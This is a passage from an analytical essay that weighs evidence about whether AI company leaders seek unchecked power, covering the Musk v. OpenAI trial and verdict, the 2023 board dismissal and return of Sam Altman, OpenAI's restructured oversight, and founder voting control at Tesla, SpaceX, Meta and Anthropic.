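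OpenAI had told a similar story in its January 2026 post, so Altman did not invent it on the witness stand. But both accounts come from OpenAI's side, more than eight years after the conversation. Sutskever and Brockman did not mention Musk's children in their September 2017 email, although they discussed his wish for control in detail. They may have thought the remark too casual to include. If Musk said it, the remark suggests he had not thought hard about who should control AGI after him. That is worrying in a different way from a settled wish to found a dynasty.

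Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility. Molo began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year before the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Sutskever was not a defendant and had left OpenAI to start a rival company. He had doubted both Musk and Altman at different times, so his 2017 email is hard to dismiss as the work of someone who had simply taken Altman's side.

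### The verdict of 18 May

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, barred both claims before them, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case.

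Musk filed the suit in August 2024 and said that he had discovered the full extent of the deception only in 2023. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) infers that the jurors believed he had noticed the conduct he was complaining about more than three years before he sued. This counts against his claim that he learned of it so late, but shows nothing about why he wanted control in 2017.

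The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit, or whether Brockman and Altman had misled Musk. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted wrongly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", which overstated the verdict much as Toberoff had overstated the January ruling.

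Toberoff promised to appeal. The judge suggested this would be difficult, because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Even a successful appeal on this point would only reopen the case. If a jury later found that OpenAI's leaders broke a promise about its structure, the leaders could have done so for money, for power or because they thought the mission required it.

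### What a refusal reveals

A negotiation can show what people value, because they have to choose what to give up. In 2017 Musk could have had a leading role and a large stake in OpenAI, which he thought might decide the fate of the world. He ended the talks when his co-founders objected to his terms for control, and he later left the board. That choice is stronger evidence that he cared about control than anything he has told an interviewer.

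Still, people ask for more than they expect to get, and Musk's emails show how hard it is to tell a bargaining move from a final position. On 28 August he wrote "I've had enough" but kept negotiating, and two weeks later he said he had "a really good feeling" about the talks. On 20 September he wrote "I've had enough" again and meant it. Someone who saw only the August message would have wrongly concluded that Musk would rather lose the deal than discuss limits on his control. His demand for majority ownership may also have been an opening bid, although his co-founders did not think so.

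Investors who expect to provide most of the money often ask for most of the shares and votes, whether or not they want lasting power. If OpenAI's account of the talks is right, Musk also had a practical reason for his demands, because he said he had been burned before by not having full control. Refusing to sign any limit on how long his control would last would be rarer, and better evidence of power ambition, but only Altman's testimony and the loose draft of 13 September support the claim that he refused.

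The people who rejected Musk's terms had mixed motives too. In one email, they wrote that nobody should be able to become an AGI dictator and offered to make themselves "easily firable". But they also stood to gain if Musk left. Under a plan that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed, each would have owned 11% of the company and Musk a bare majority. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and Brockman now has a stake worth many times the billion dollars he once wondered about. People who want nobody to have control and people who want it for themselves would both oppose giving it to someone else.

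By 2026 the witnesses were rivals, and each had a strong incentive to remember 2017 in a way that helped their side. Musk had started xAI in 2023, and he was asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to make OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. The emails deserve more weight than the testimony because their writers did not know who would sue whom. The most reliable are those that work against the person who wrote them, such as Musk's claim to initial control and Brockman's admission that he and others wanted Musk out.

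Uneven disclosure also makes comparisons between leaders unfair. As far as the public knows, no lawsuit has made public the founders' talks about who would control Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and no court can order Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to produce a diary. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis may have written nothing as awkward as what the OpenAI founders wrote, or they may have written something similar and never had to hand it over.

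## Resistance to board oversight

In 2017, OpenAI's founders argued about who would control a company they had not yet created. In 2023, OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive and lost the power struggle that followed. Most of the people involved have since described these events under oath because of Musk's lawsuit.

### What a board is for

A board of directors hires the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. In most companies it does this on behalf of shareholders. A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors are supposed to protect its mission instead. Until 2025, a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties, Local News Matters reports. Musk's lawyers had paid him at least $300,000 for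 his work on the case, but few experts would dispute this point.

Directors usually work part-time and know mostly what management tells them. A chief executive who keeps bad news from them can make their legal powers useless without changing them. Pushing out directors who ask awkward questions has much the same effect. Both kinds of conduct are directly relevant to judging a leader's ambition for power.

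Ordinary chief executives also leave things out when they report to the board, and many have a say in who joins it. It is more worrying if a leader hides actions that the directors would have stopped.

There is no reliable count of clashes between chief executives and boards, since most never become public. Dismissals are easier to count, and boards of large American companies typically force out only a few per cent of chief executives a year, so Altman's dismissal was unusual. But to judge how much his conduct reveals, an observer would need to know how often chief executives with no wish to escape control keep important things from their directors.

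### Five days in November 2023

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he said he had waited to act on his doubts about Altman until most of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. He then took his concerns to the three independent directors: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora.

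OpenAI board members asked Ilya Sutskever for evidence about Sam Altman's conduct, and he sent them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

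*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call the next day and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to the New Yorker's investigation, as quoted by thezvi. Microsoft offered to hire him, Greg Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. By Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

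In the early hours of Monday, Altman texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". Walking away would have been good evidence against power ambition. But the text, sent to an ally during a negotiation, did not commit him to anything, and he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already rejected one proposed line-up for the board.

Altman testified that he first proposed replacing the directors with four people, including himself (KQED, 2026). He returned without a board seat. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said Altman had nevertheless proposed all three members of the new board (Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo) in his talks with Nadella. Altman replied that he had no power to appoint anyone and had only said which boards he would be willing to work for.

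Sam Altman's demand that the old directors leave is weak evidence of ambition, because most executives would refuse to return to a board that had just fired them. He also accepted an outside investigation and a new board that included Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. Someone determined to be free of every check would have resisted both. However, Altman was able to negotiate over who would sit on the board that could dismiss him again, which few dismissed chief executives get to do.

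### What the witnesses knew

The witnesses against Altman mixed things they had seen for themselves with things they had heard and conclusions they had drawn:

| Witness | Saw or heard directly | Learned from others | Concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Altman told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would run | Many of the memo's other examples, mostly from Murati | Altman lied habitually and should go |
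| Toner | Altman told the board that a new model needed no safety review | Senior executives' complaints about Altman | Altman did not want to help the board oversee him |
| McCauley | Her own opinion on whether Toner should leave the board | What Altman had told another director about that opinion | The board could not trust what Altman told it |
| Murati | Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip safety review | A different account from the company's top lawyer | Altman's statement was untrue, but he should stay |

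Murati's account of the safety review is the strongest single piece of evidence because she spoke to both Altman and Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to examine risky models before release. Murati testified that she raised Altman's claim about the review with Kwon, and that the two men's accounts did not match. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

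Murati said she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, but Toner testified that GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same model, came out in November 2023 without a review (Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*). Sutskever, whose memo covered the episode, said he did not know whether the model had gone through the board. Company records could presumably show which account is right.

Sutskever had relied on Murati for much else. The memo claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he never checked it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, disputes that it fired Altman. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon either. He said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that no new facts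 had changed his view of the safety-review episode.

Toner's best-known complaint is that the board found out about ChatGPT's launch from social media. She said this on a podcast in May 2024, where she also accused Altman of "outright lying to the board" in some cases (Fortune (2024)), and repeated the complaint under oath, Daily Journal reports. Her view of his motive is an inference, since she testified that the board's ignorance led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company (Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

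OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect a sensation, so Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention. That would not as easily explain his alleged silence about Microsoft's release of an early version of GPT-4 in India without the required safety approval. The New Yorker reported that Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning the release, and that McCauley heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting.

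Altman is also alleged to have misled a director while trying to remove Toner from the board. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that included criticism of OpenAI, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Altman told her the paper concerned him. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony that he then misrepresented to another director her position on removing Toner. McCauley knew her own position, but the other director would have to confirm what Altman said. In December 2023 a person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board.

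If McCauley is right, Altman was using a false statement to try to remove someone who could vote to fire him, which comes closer to power ambition than anything about ChatGPT. But wanting Toner gone was not sinister in itself. Sutskever, who wanted Altman out, also thought her paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave.

The four witnesses are not four independent pieces of evidence, because Sutskever and the independent directors all relied on Murati. The notes Dario Amodei kept before he left OpenAI in 2020 are more independent, and he wrote them before he had a rival company to promote. The New Yorker reported that the notes describe Altman denying that a contract with Microsoft contained a certain clause, even after Amodei had read the clause aloud. Altman said he did not remember this.

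Some evidence about disclosure favors Altman. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, had misgivings about a proposed deal with Helion, a fusion energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. But by her account, the two men had disclosed their interests to the board, and they did not vote on the deal. She had little reason to protect Altman, since she has four children with Musk and now works for one of his companies.

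### Altman's defence and the board's mistakes

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (MEXC, *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line*, 2026). He blamed his 2023 dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He said that he had been angry and hurt, and that he returned because he loved the mission and what the company had built. The verdict did not settle whether he or the directors were right about the dismissal.

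An outside investigation supported part of Altman's account. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that worries about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal, and that the directors had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board then gave him a seat.

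This leaves open whether Altman misled the board, because a chief executive can do so without making dismissal compulsory. OpenAI never released a full report. As thezvi reads the New Yorker article, the investigation looked narrowly for possible crimes and ended in oral briefings. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received a briefing, but a person with direct knowledge called this a lie. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation.

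The employees' letter is good evidence that the board had lost the company's confidence, but it is weak support for conclusions about Altman's motives, since most signers had never watched him deal with a board. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

Murati was the first to sign, although her complaints had contributed to Altman's removal. She testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner, however, complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realizing that "she was the wind".

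Sutskever signed as well. He told the jury that he was trying to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), so his change of sides does not mean that he withdrew his accusations. When he gave his deposition, he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, which gave him some reason to go easy on Altman, although running a competing company gave him a reason not to.

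He nonetheless criticized the board, calling the process rushed and blaming the directors' inexperience. His memo had suggested people they might talk to, but he knew of no attempt to follow up. He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and Toner answered that its destruction would be consistent with its mission. A nonprofit's directors may have to consider closing it, but her answer was unlikely to win over people whose jobs depended on OpenAI.

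The secrecy created a problem that better directors might also have struggled with. Sutskever expected Altman to stop any inquiry he learned about, so nobody asked Altman for his side, and the directors could not find out whether he had a good answer.

Sutskever testified that, over the weekend of the crisis, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He was on a call in which Anthropic's executives, including Amodei, expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately, and he did not know which side had started them. If Altman's fight to keep OpenAI counts as a sign of ambition, so does Amodei's interest in running it, although most chief executives would have taken that call.

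### Three explanations

At least three explanations fit much of this evidence. They make different predictions about how Altman would behave under a strong, well-informed board that refused him something he badly wanted:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What Altman would do after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Power ambition | He allegedly misled directors about a safety review and about a colleague's view of Toner | Go ahead in secret, or try to replace the directors who refused |
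| Avoidance of conflict | Colleagues say he told people what they wanted to hear, even about small things | Accept it, but perhaps give different people different accounts of it |
| Impatience with a weak board | The directors were inexperienced, and one had published criticism of the company | Argue openly, then accept it from directors he respected |

Ronan Farrow, who reported on Altman for the New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, leans towards explaining Altman's conduct as avoidance of conflict. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, he says Altman talked about the deep roots of his people-pleasing. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people and found no single damning act, only a long series of smaller ones. Some had nothing to do with control. For example, colleagues recalled that Altman claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of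 the worst in the office. Altman said this was probably a joke.

The memo contains a similar example, a complaint that Altman neither accepted nor rejected conditions Amodei had set for how OpenAI should run its research. A leader mainly interested in control would probably have rejected them. Murati testified that after his return, Altman still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. This is evidence against the idea that a weak board caused all the trouble, although she was describing how he treated his staff, not the new directors.

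Conflict avoidance does not fully explain a leader's attempt to remove a director, since the attempt invites a fight. However, someone who hates confrontation might go about it by misreporting a colleague's opinion. A habit of pleasing people can also weaken oversight even when the leader has no wish for unchecked power, because directors who hear only what they want to hear cannot do their job.

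The New Yorker reported that, in OpenAI's early years, Altman privately agreed to resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. Brockman said that Altman had insisted on this himself and called it "purely altruistic". Altman disputed the magazine's description of a secret deal, and said he had taken the job only because the others asked him. Someone who wanted unchecked power would have had no obvious reason to volunteer such a promise. But he could have broken it with few consequences, and directors were alarmed to learn that it gave two colleagues a role that belonged to the board. The promise was never tested, because in 2023 Sutskever wanted Altman out and Brockman did not.

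Sutskever doubts that anyone without a talent for power will end up in charge of AGI. He said in his deposition that choosing the person in charge would be like choosing between politicians, and that a saint would find it very hard to get the job. If he is right, skill at winning boardroom fights will not help much in telling the heads of AI companies apart.

### Oversight since the 2025 restructuring

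In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, much like the b-corp in Brockman's 2017 notes. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the corporation and appoints all its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*.

These are strong powers, but mostly the same people sit on both boards. When the restructuring took effect, Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

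Altman sits on both boards. When Molo asked him whether he would ever fire himself, he said he had "no plans" to. He also said, correctly, that chief executives almost always sit on their companies' boards. Amodei sits on Anthropic's. One seat does not give Altman control of either board, but the other directors know that when the board fired him in 2023, he returned within days and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

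Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that the OpenAI Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the old board was in 2023. He mainly worries that they could harm investors and defeat their own purpose. He thinks the old board did so when its attempt to make OpenAI safer led the company to lose its most safety-minded directors and researchers. He also says that Altman selected the current board, which goes further than Altman's own account that he only said whom he would work for.

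Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the directors, but a large enough majority of investors can abolish it. He expects this threat to keep the trustees from going too far. It could also protect a chief executive. If the trustees' directors tried to dismiss Amodei and investors sided with him, as Microsoft sided with Altman, the investors could abolish the trust. Gioino notes that nobody has yet tested the arrangement under pressure.

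Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general who approved its restructuring to loosen the terms if those terms got in the way of selling shares to the public. Investors' demands could easily explain a request to change how the company divides its profits, but they would be a less convincing explanation if Altman asked to end the Foundation's power to replace the directors who can fire him.

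## Demands for personal voting control

Sam Altman had to negotiate his return to OpenAI because he could not outvote the directors who fired him. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, so a founder with more than half of the votes can replace any board that opposes him. Some founders secure that many votes before they sell shares to the public. American law requires them to publish the terms, which are firmer evidence than an interview or a leaked text.

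### Votes without ownership

Super-voting shares carry several votes each. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and its founder owns 100 of them. If every share has one vote, the founder has 10% of the votes. If the founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, the founder has a majority:

Founder's share of the votes = (100 × 10) ÷ (100 × 10 + 900) = 53%

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs to own just over one-eleventh of the company (9.1%) to hold a majority of the votes. The founder can sell the rest of their shares and stay in charge.

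A voting block smaller than half also helps. Someone with 25% of the votes loses only if at least two-thirds of the other votes go against them. With 15%, opponents need about 59% of the rest. In practice, opponents need an even larger share of the other votes cast, because many small shareholders never vote.

### Musk's limit at Tesla

Every Tesla share has one vote. In January 2024 Elon Musk owned about 13% of the company, having sold many shares to buy Twitter. He wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes. He described that level as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". With less, he said, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. He also argued that at 15% or less, "dubious interests" could take the company over too easily. In 2017 he had also called 25% his minimum comfort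 level at OpenAI.

Someone who wanted unchecked power would probably want more than a quarter of the votes, but Musk may have asked only for what he could get. Tesla had gone public with equal votes for every share, and he said he had been told it was too late to add a second class with more votes. His threat to work elsewhere also gave him influence beyond his votes, since much of Tesla's share price depended on his plans for AI and robots.

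In July 2025 Musk again told investors that his control should be limited, so that he could be "thrown out if I go crazy". That October he asked what would happen if he built an "enormous robot army", meaning Tesla's planned humanoid robots for factories and homes, and could then "just be ousted at some point in the future". He said he wanted strong influence over the robots, not control of them. Few chief executives publicly link their job security to the power of what they are building, so the remark is some evidence that he cares about that power as well as the share price, though he likes to joke.

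In November 2025 Tesla shareholders approved a new pay plan for Musk with more than 75% of the votes cast, including his own. If Tesla meets targets over ten years, such as a market value of $8.5 trillion, he will receive shares equal to about 12% of the company, which would take him to roughly the 25% he had asked for. Those shares could be worth about $1 trillion. Musk said he cared about the votes and not about having more money to spend, but the plan would give him both, so we can't tell from it which he wanted more.

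### Only Musk can remove Musk

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, so it now builds the Grok models. It also rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Whoever controls SpaceX therefore also has some leverage over a rival AI company.

SpaceX published its plan to sell shares to the public in May 2026. The public would get Class A shares, with one vote each, while Class B shares have ten. investingLive (2026) reports that Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B. Those figures imply that Class B had about 89.5% of all the votes, which gives his total:

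0.895 × 93.6% + 0.105 × 12.3% = 85.1%

Selling new shares slightly diluted Musk's voting power. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, estimated that he would have 82.4% of the votes after the offering, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX later announced that the banks had used the option in full. Fortune (2026) puts his ownership stake at 42%.

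The filing also says that Musk can lose his posts as chief executive, chairman and director only if holders of most of the Class B votes agree. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), a commentary that quotes the clause in full, points out that this leaves the decision to Musk.

With more than 80% of the votes, Musk could already have replaced any directors who dismissed him. The clause takes away the brief check they still had, which was to dismiss him, as OpenAI's directors did with Altman, and have someone else run the company until he replaced them.

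This protection could also last after Musk loses his majority of the total votes. Other people own only 6.4% of Class B. If Class B shares turn into Class A when their owner sells them, as is usual in such companies, Musk could sell most of his stake and still control the Class B vote. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a letter to a related rule that would let Class B holders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share existed (CII, 2026).

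Musk has long said that SpaceX needs protection from impatient investors. In 2013 he told employees that he was reluctant to take it public before it had a way to get people to Mars, because stock market investors would punish a company for working on something so distant. He said this ten years before he founded xAI, so he is unlikely to have invented this reason to justify controlling an AI company. He has also been dismissed before, in 2000, when the board of the company that became PayPal replaced him as chief executive while he was travelling.

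These are good reasons for wanting a majority of the votes, but they are harder to reconcile with what he said at Tesla. If a company needs to be able to remove Musk in case he goes crazy, a company with rockets, satellites and advanced AI needs that ability at least as much. His defenders can correctly say that he was talking only about Tesla, that he had controlled SpaceX for years, and that everyone who bought the shares could read the terms. So he broke no promise, but his stated limit is also a poor guide to what he will accept when he has the bargaining power to set the terms.

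### Zuckerberg and the founders of Anthropic

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, according to Webull, through shares with ten votes each. In a recording leaked in 2019, he told employees that without voting control he would have been fired several times. One of the tensest periods came in 2006, when he turned down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for the company although many colleagues wanted to sell.

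In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away nearly all of his wealth and remain in control. Shareholders sued, and he dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. He said the share price had risen enough for him to fund his philanthropy and keep control for at least 20 years without the new shares. The plan is unusually clear evidence of his priorities because it shows that he wanted to keep his voting control even while giving away nearly all of his money.

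Anthropic's founders have an arrangement with the same effect. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Dario Amodei and his co-founders would get extra votes for the first time. A month later, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) put their share of the vote at 50.1%. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, confirms both reports, although the mechanism differs from ordinary super-voting shares. A company owned by seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which pays nothing but has 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many other shares exist.

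Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. By his figures, the seven together own about 10% of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes. The public bought shares on these terms, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

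This control is weaker than Musk's or Zuckerberg's because it belongs to a group in which Amodei has one of seven votes. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that any four of the founders can decide how to use the Class F share, which he finds worryingly few. But Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would still need the support of two of the other five. If most of the founders can't agree, the share follows the public's vote, and it disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

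The founders also don't choose most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust does, and its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, can also remove the directors they elect. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders control the other three seats. If the board dismissed Amodei, the founders could not replace those four directors with their own votes.

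The S-1 therefore supports Anthropic's description of the Trust as a check on the company, but the check is incomplete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders have their own class of shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. These employees may not be much of an obstacle to a popular chief executive, given that nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023. Stokel-Walker adds that the founders helped to choose the first trustees. He quotes Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and calls relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

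The Trust's powers are also indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can pick directors who would block a dangerous release but cannot block it themselves.

The lawyers who drafted the Trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted experts in AI and ethics to eventually elect most of the board. Setting up such a body is moderate evidence against an ambition for permanent control, because a founder who wanted to be impossible to remove would have avoided it. Adding the Class F share three years later is evidence for that ambition. Anthropic justifies the share by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped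 to be stewards of our mission", a claim almost any founder would make.

| Leader | Share of votes | Who can dismiss the leader? | Who can replace those people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk at Tesla | Well under half | The board | Shareholders |
| Musk at SpaceX | About 82% | Class B holders, meaning Musk | Nobody, while he keeps most of Class B |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | About 60% | The board | Zuckerberg |
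| Amodei at Anthropic | One-seventh of a group with 50.1% | The board | Mostly the Trust |
| Altman at OpenAI | No super-voting shares | The board | The OpenAI Foundation |

### Control without votes

Altman looks like one of the weakest leaders in this table, but he was the only one of the four whose board dismissed him and then had to take him back. He also has powers that don't come from owning shares. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's safety rules, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release, but only after the chief executive has decided. The committee has become somewhat more independent since the restructuring took effect, because the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings without voting.

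Demis Hassabis has almost no votes at Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's leaders argued that no single company should control very powerful AI. Their request would have reduced Google's power and increased their own, so it is about equally consistent with a sincere fear of concentrated power and a wish to have no boss. The oversight they proposed for themselves would matter more as evidence of their motives than their wish for independence from Google. The Journal reported that they had discussed a nonprofit-like structure, which would at least have limited their financial gain.

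### What a common arrangement reveals

Unequal voting is now too common among technology companies to reveal much about a founder. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies (48%) that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. If 10% of technology founders have power ambition and all of them insist on unequal votes, then by Bayes' rule a founder who lists with unequal votes has about a 21% chance of having power ambition (10 ÷ 48), and the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. These are the highest possible values with this base rate, because both would fall if some ambitious founders accepted equal votes.

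Across all industries, 41% of the companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. A rise this large is unlikely to come mainly from greater ambition among founders. More of them were probably able to demand control because investors were competing to buy into their companies.

Keeping control of a start-up used to mean accepting a less valuable company, according to Noam Wasserman, who studied thousands of start-ups at Harvard Business School. Founders need money and talented colleagues to grow, and investors and senior recruits want shares and influence in return. Wasserman therefore described founders as choosing between being rich and being king. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), he compared 6,130 American start-ups by whether a founder still controlled the board, the chief executive's job, both or neither.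 Each additional kind of control was associated with a 17% to 22% lower valuation. In an earlier study of 212 start-ups, half of the founders had lost the chief executive's job by the time the company was three years old.

If control costs a founder that much, his choice to keep it is evidence of what he values. Some of the difference in valuation may have another cause, since a founder will keep control of a start-up that nobody wants to fund whether or not he loves control. A founder may also refuse to step aside because he believes, rightly or wrongly, that he will run the company best. Zuckerberg was right to think in 2006 that Facebook was worth far more than $1 billion, so his refusal to sell looks in hindsight like good business as much as love of control.

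The leaders of the most sought-after AI companies hardly face Wasserman's choice between wealth and control. Investors paid about $94 billion for Anthropic shares that can't decide a vote. Ritter's data suggest that investors who buy such shares have not usually done worse for it. Technology companies with unequal voting rights have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal voting rights have trailed slightly. This may be because the strongest companies are the ones whose founders can demand control. In any case, founders who can have both wealth and control reveal little about their desire for power by accepting both.

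A wish to control one's own company is also much narrower than an ambition for power. It becomes more relevant when the founder seeks protection from people who could check how he uses the company's power, so the SpaceX removal clause is more informative than the 82% of votes. Clauses that stop a board from dismissing a named chief executive are much rarer than lopsided voting, which has plenty of precedents. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold non-voting shares to the public in 2017.

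Nobody has counted such clauses, so any likelihood ratio is a guess. If 10% of founders with power ambition would insist on one, and 2% of other founders would, then insisting on one would raise a 10% prior probability of power ambition to about 36%. The fairest comparison is with founders who could have got such a clause, because most never have the chance. Page and Brin in 2004, Zuckerberg in 2012 and Anthropic's founders in 2026 all had great bargaining power when their companies went public, and all left the dismissal of the chief executive to a board. That makes Musk's clause look more like a choice and less like standard practice. But three companies are a very small sample, and Musk's history with PayPal gives him a reason, which the other founders lacked, to want the clause.

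### Protection from worse owners

The best argument for founder control is that someone will control the company anyway. Without founder control, a hedge fund could buy enough shares to force cuts in safety research, or a rival could take over the company and abandon its mission. Anthropic was still private when Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. A listed company might face shareholders who wanted it to accept such terms, and the founders' 50.1% of the votes would help it keep refusing.

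This argument justifies some protections better than others. A majority of votes on mergers and board elections is enough to stop a hostile takeover. Barring directors from dismissing the chief executive adds little protection against one, especially when the founder already elects those directors. Musk could reply that even friendly directors can panic, and that OpenAI's board nearly destroyed the company in five days. But the clause would protect him equally well from directors who had good reason to dismiss him.

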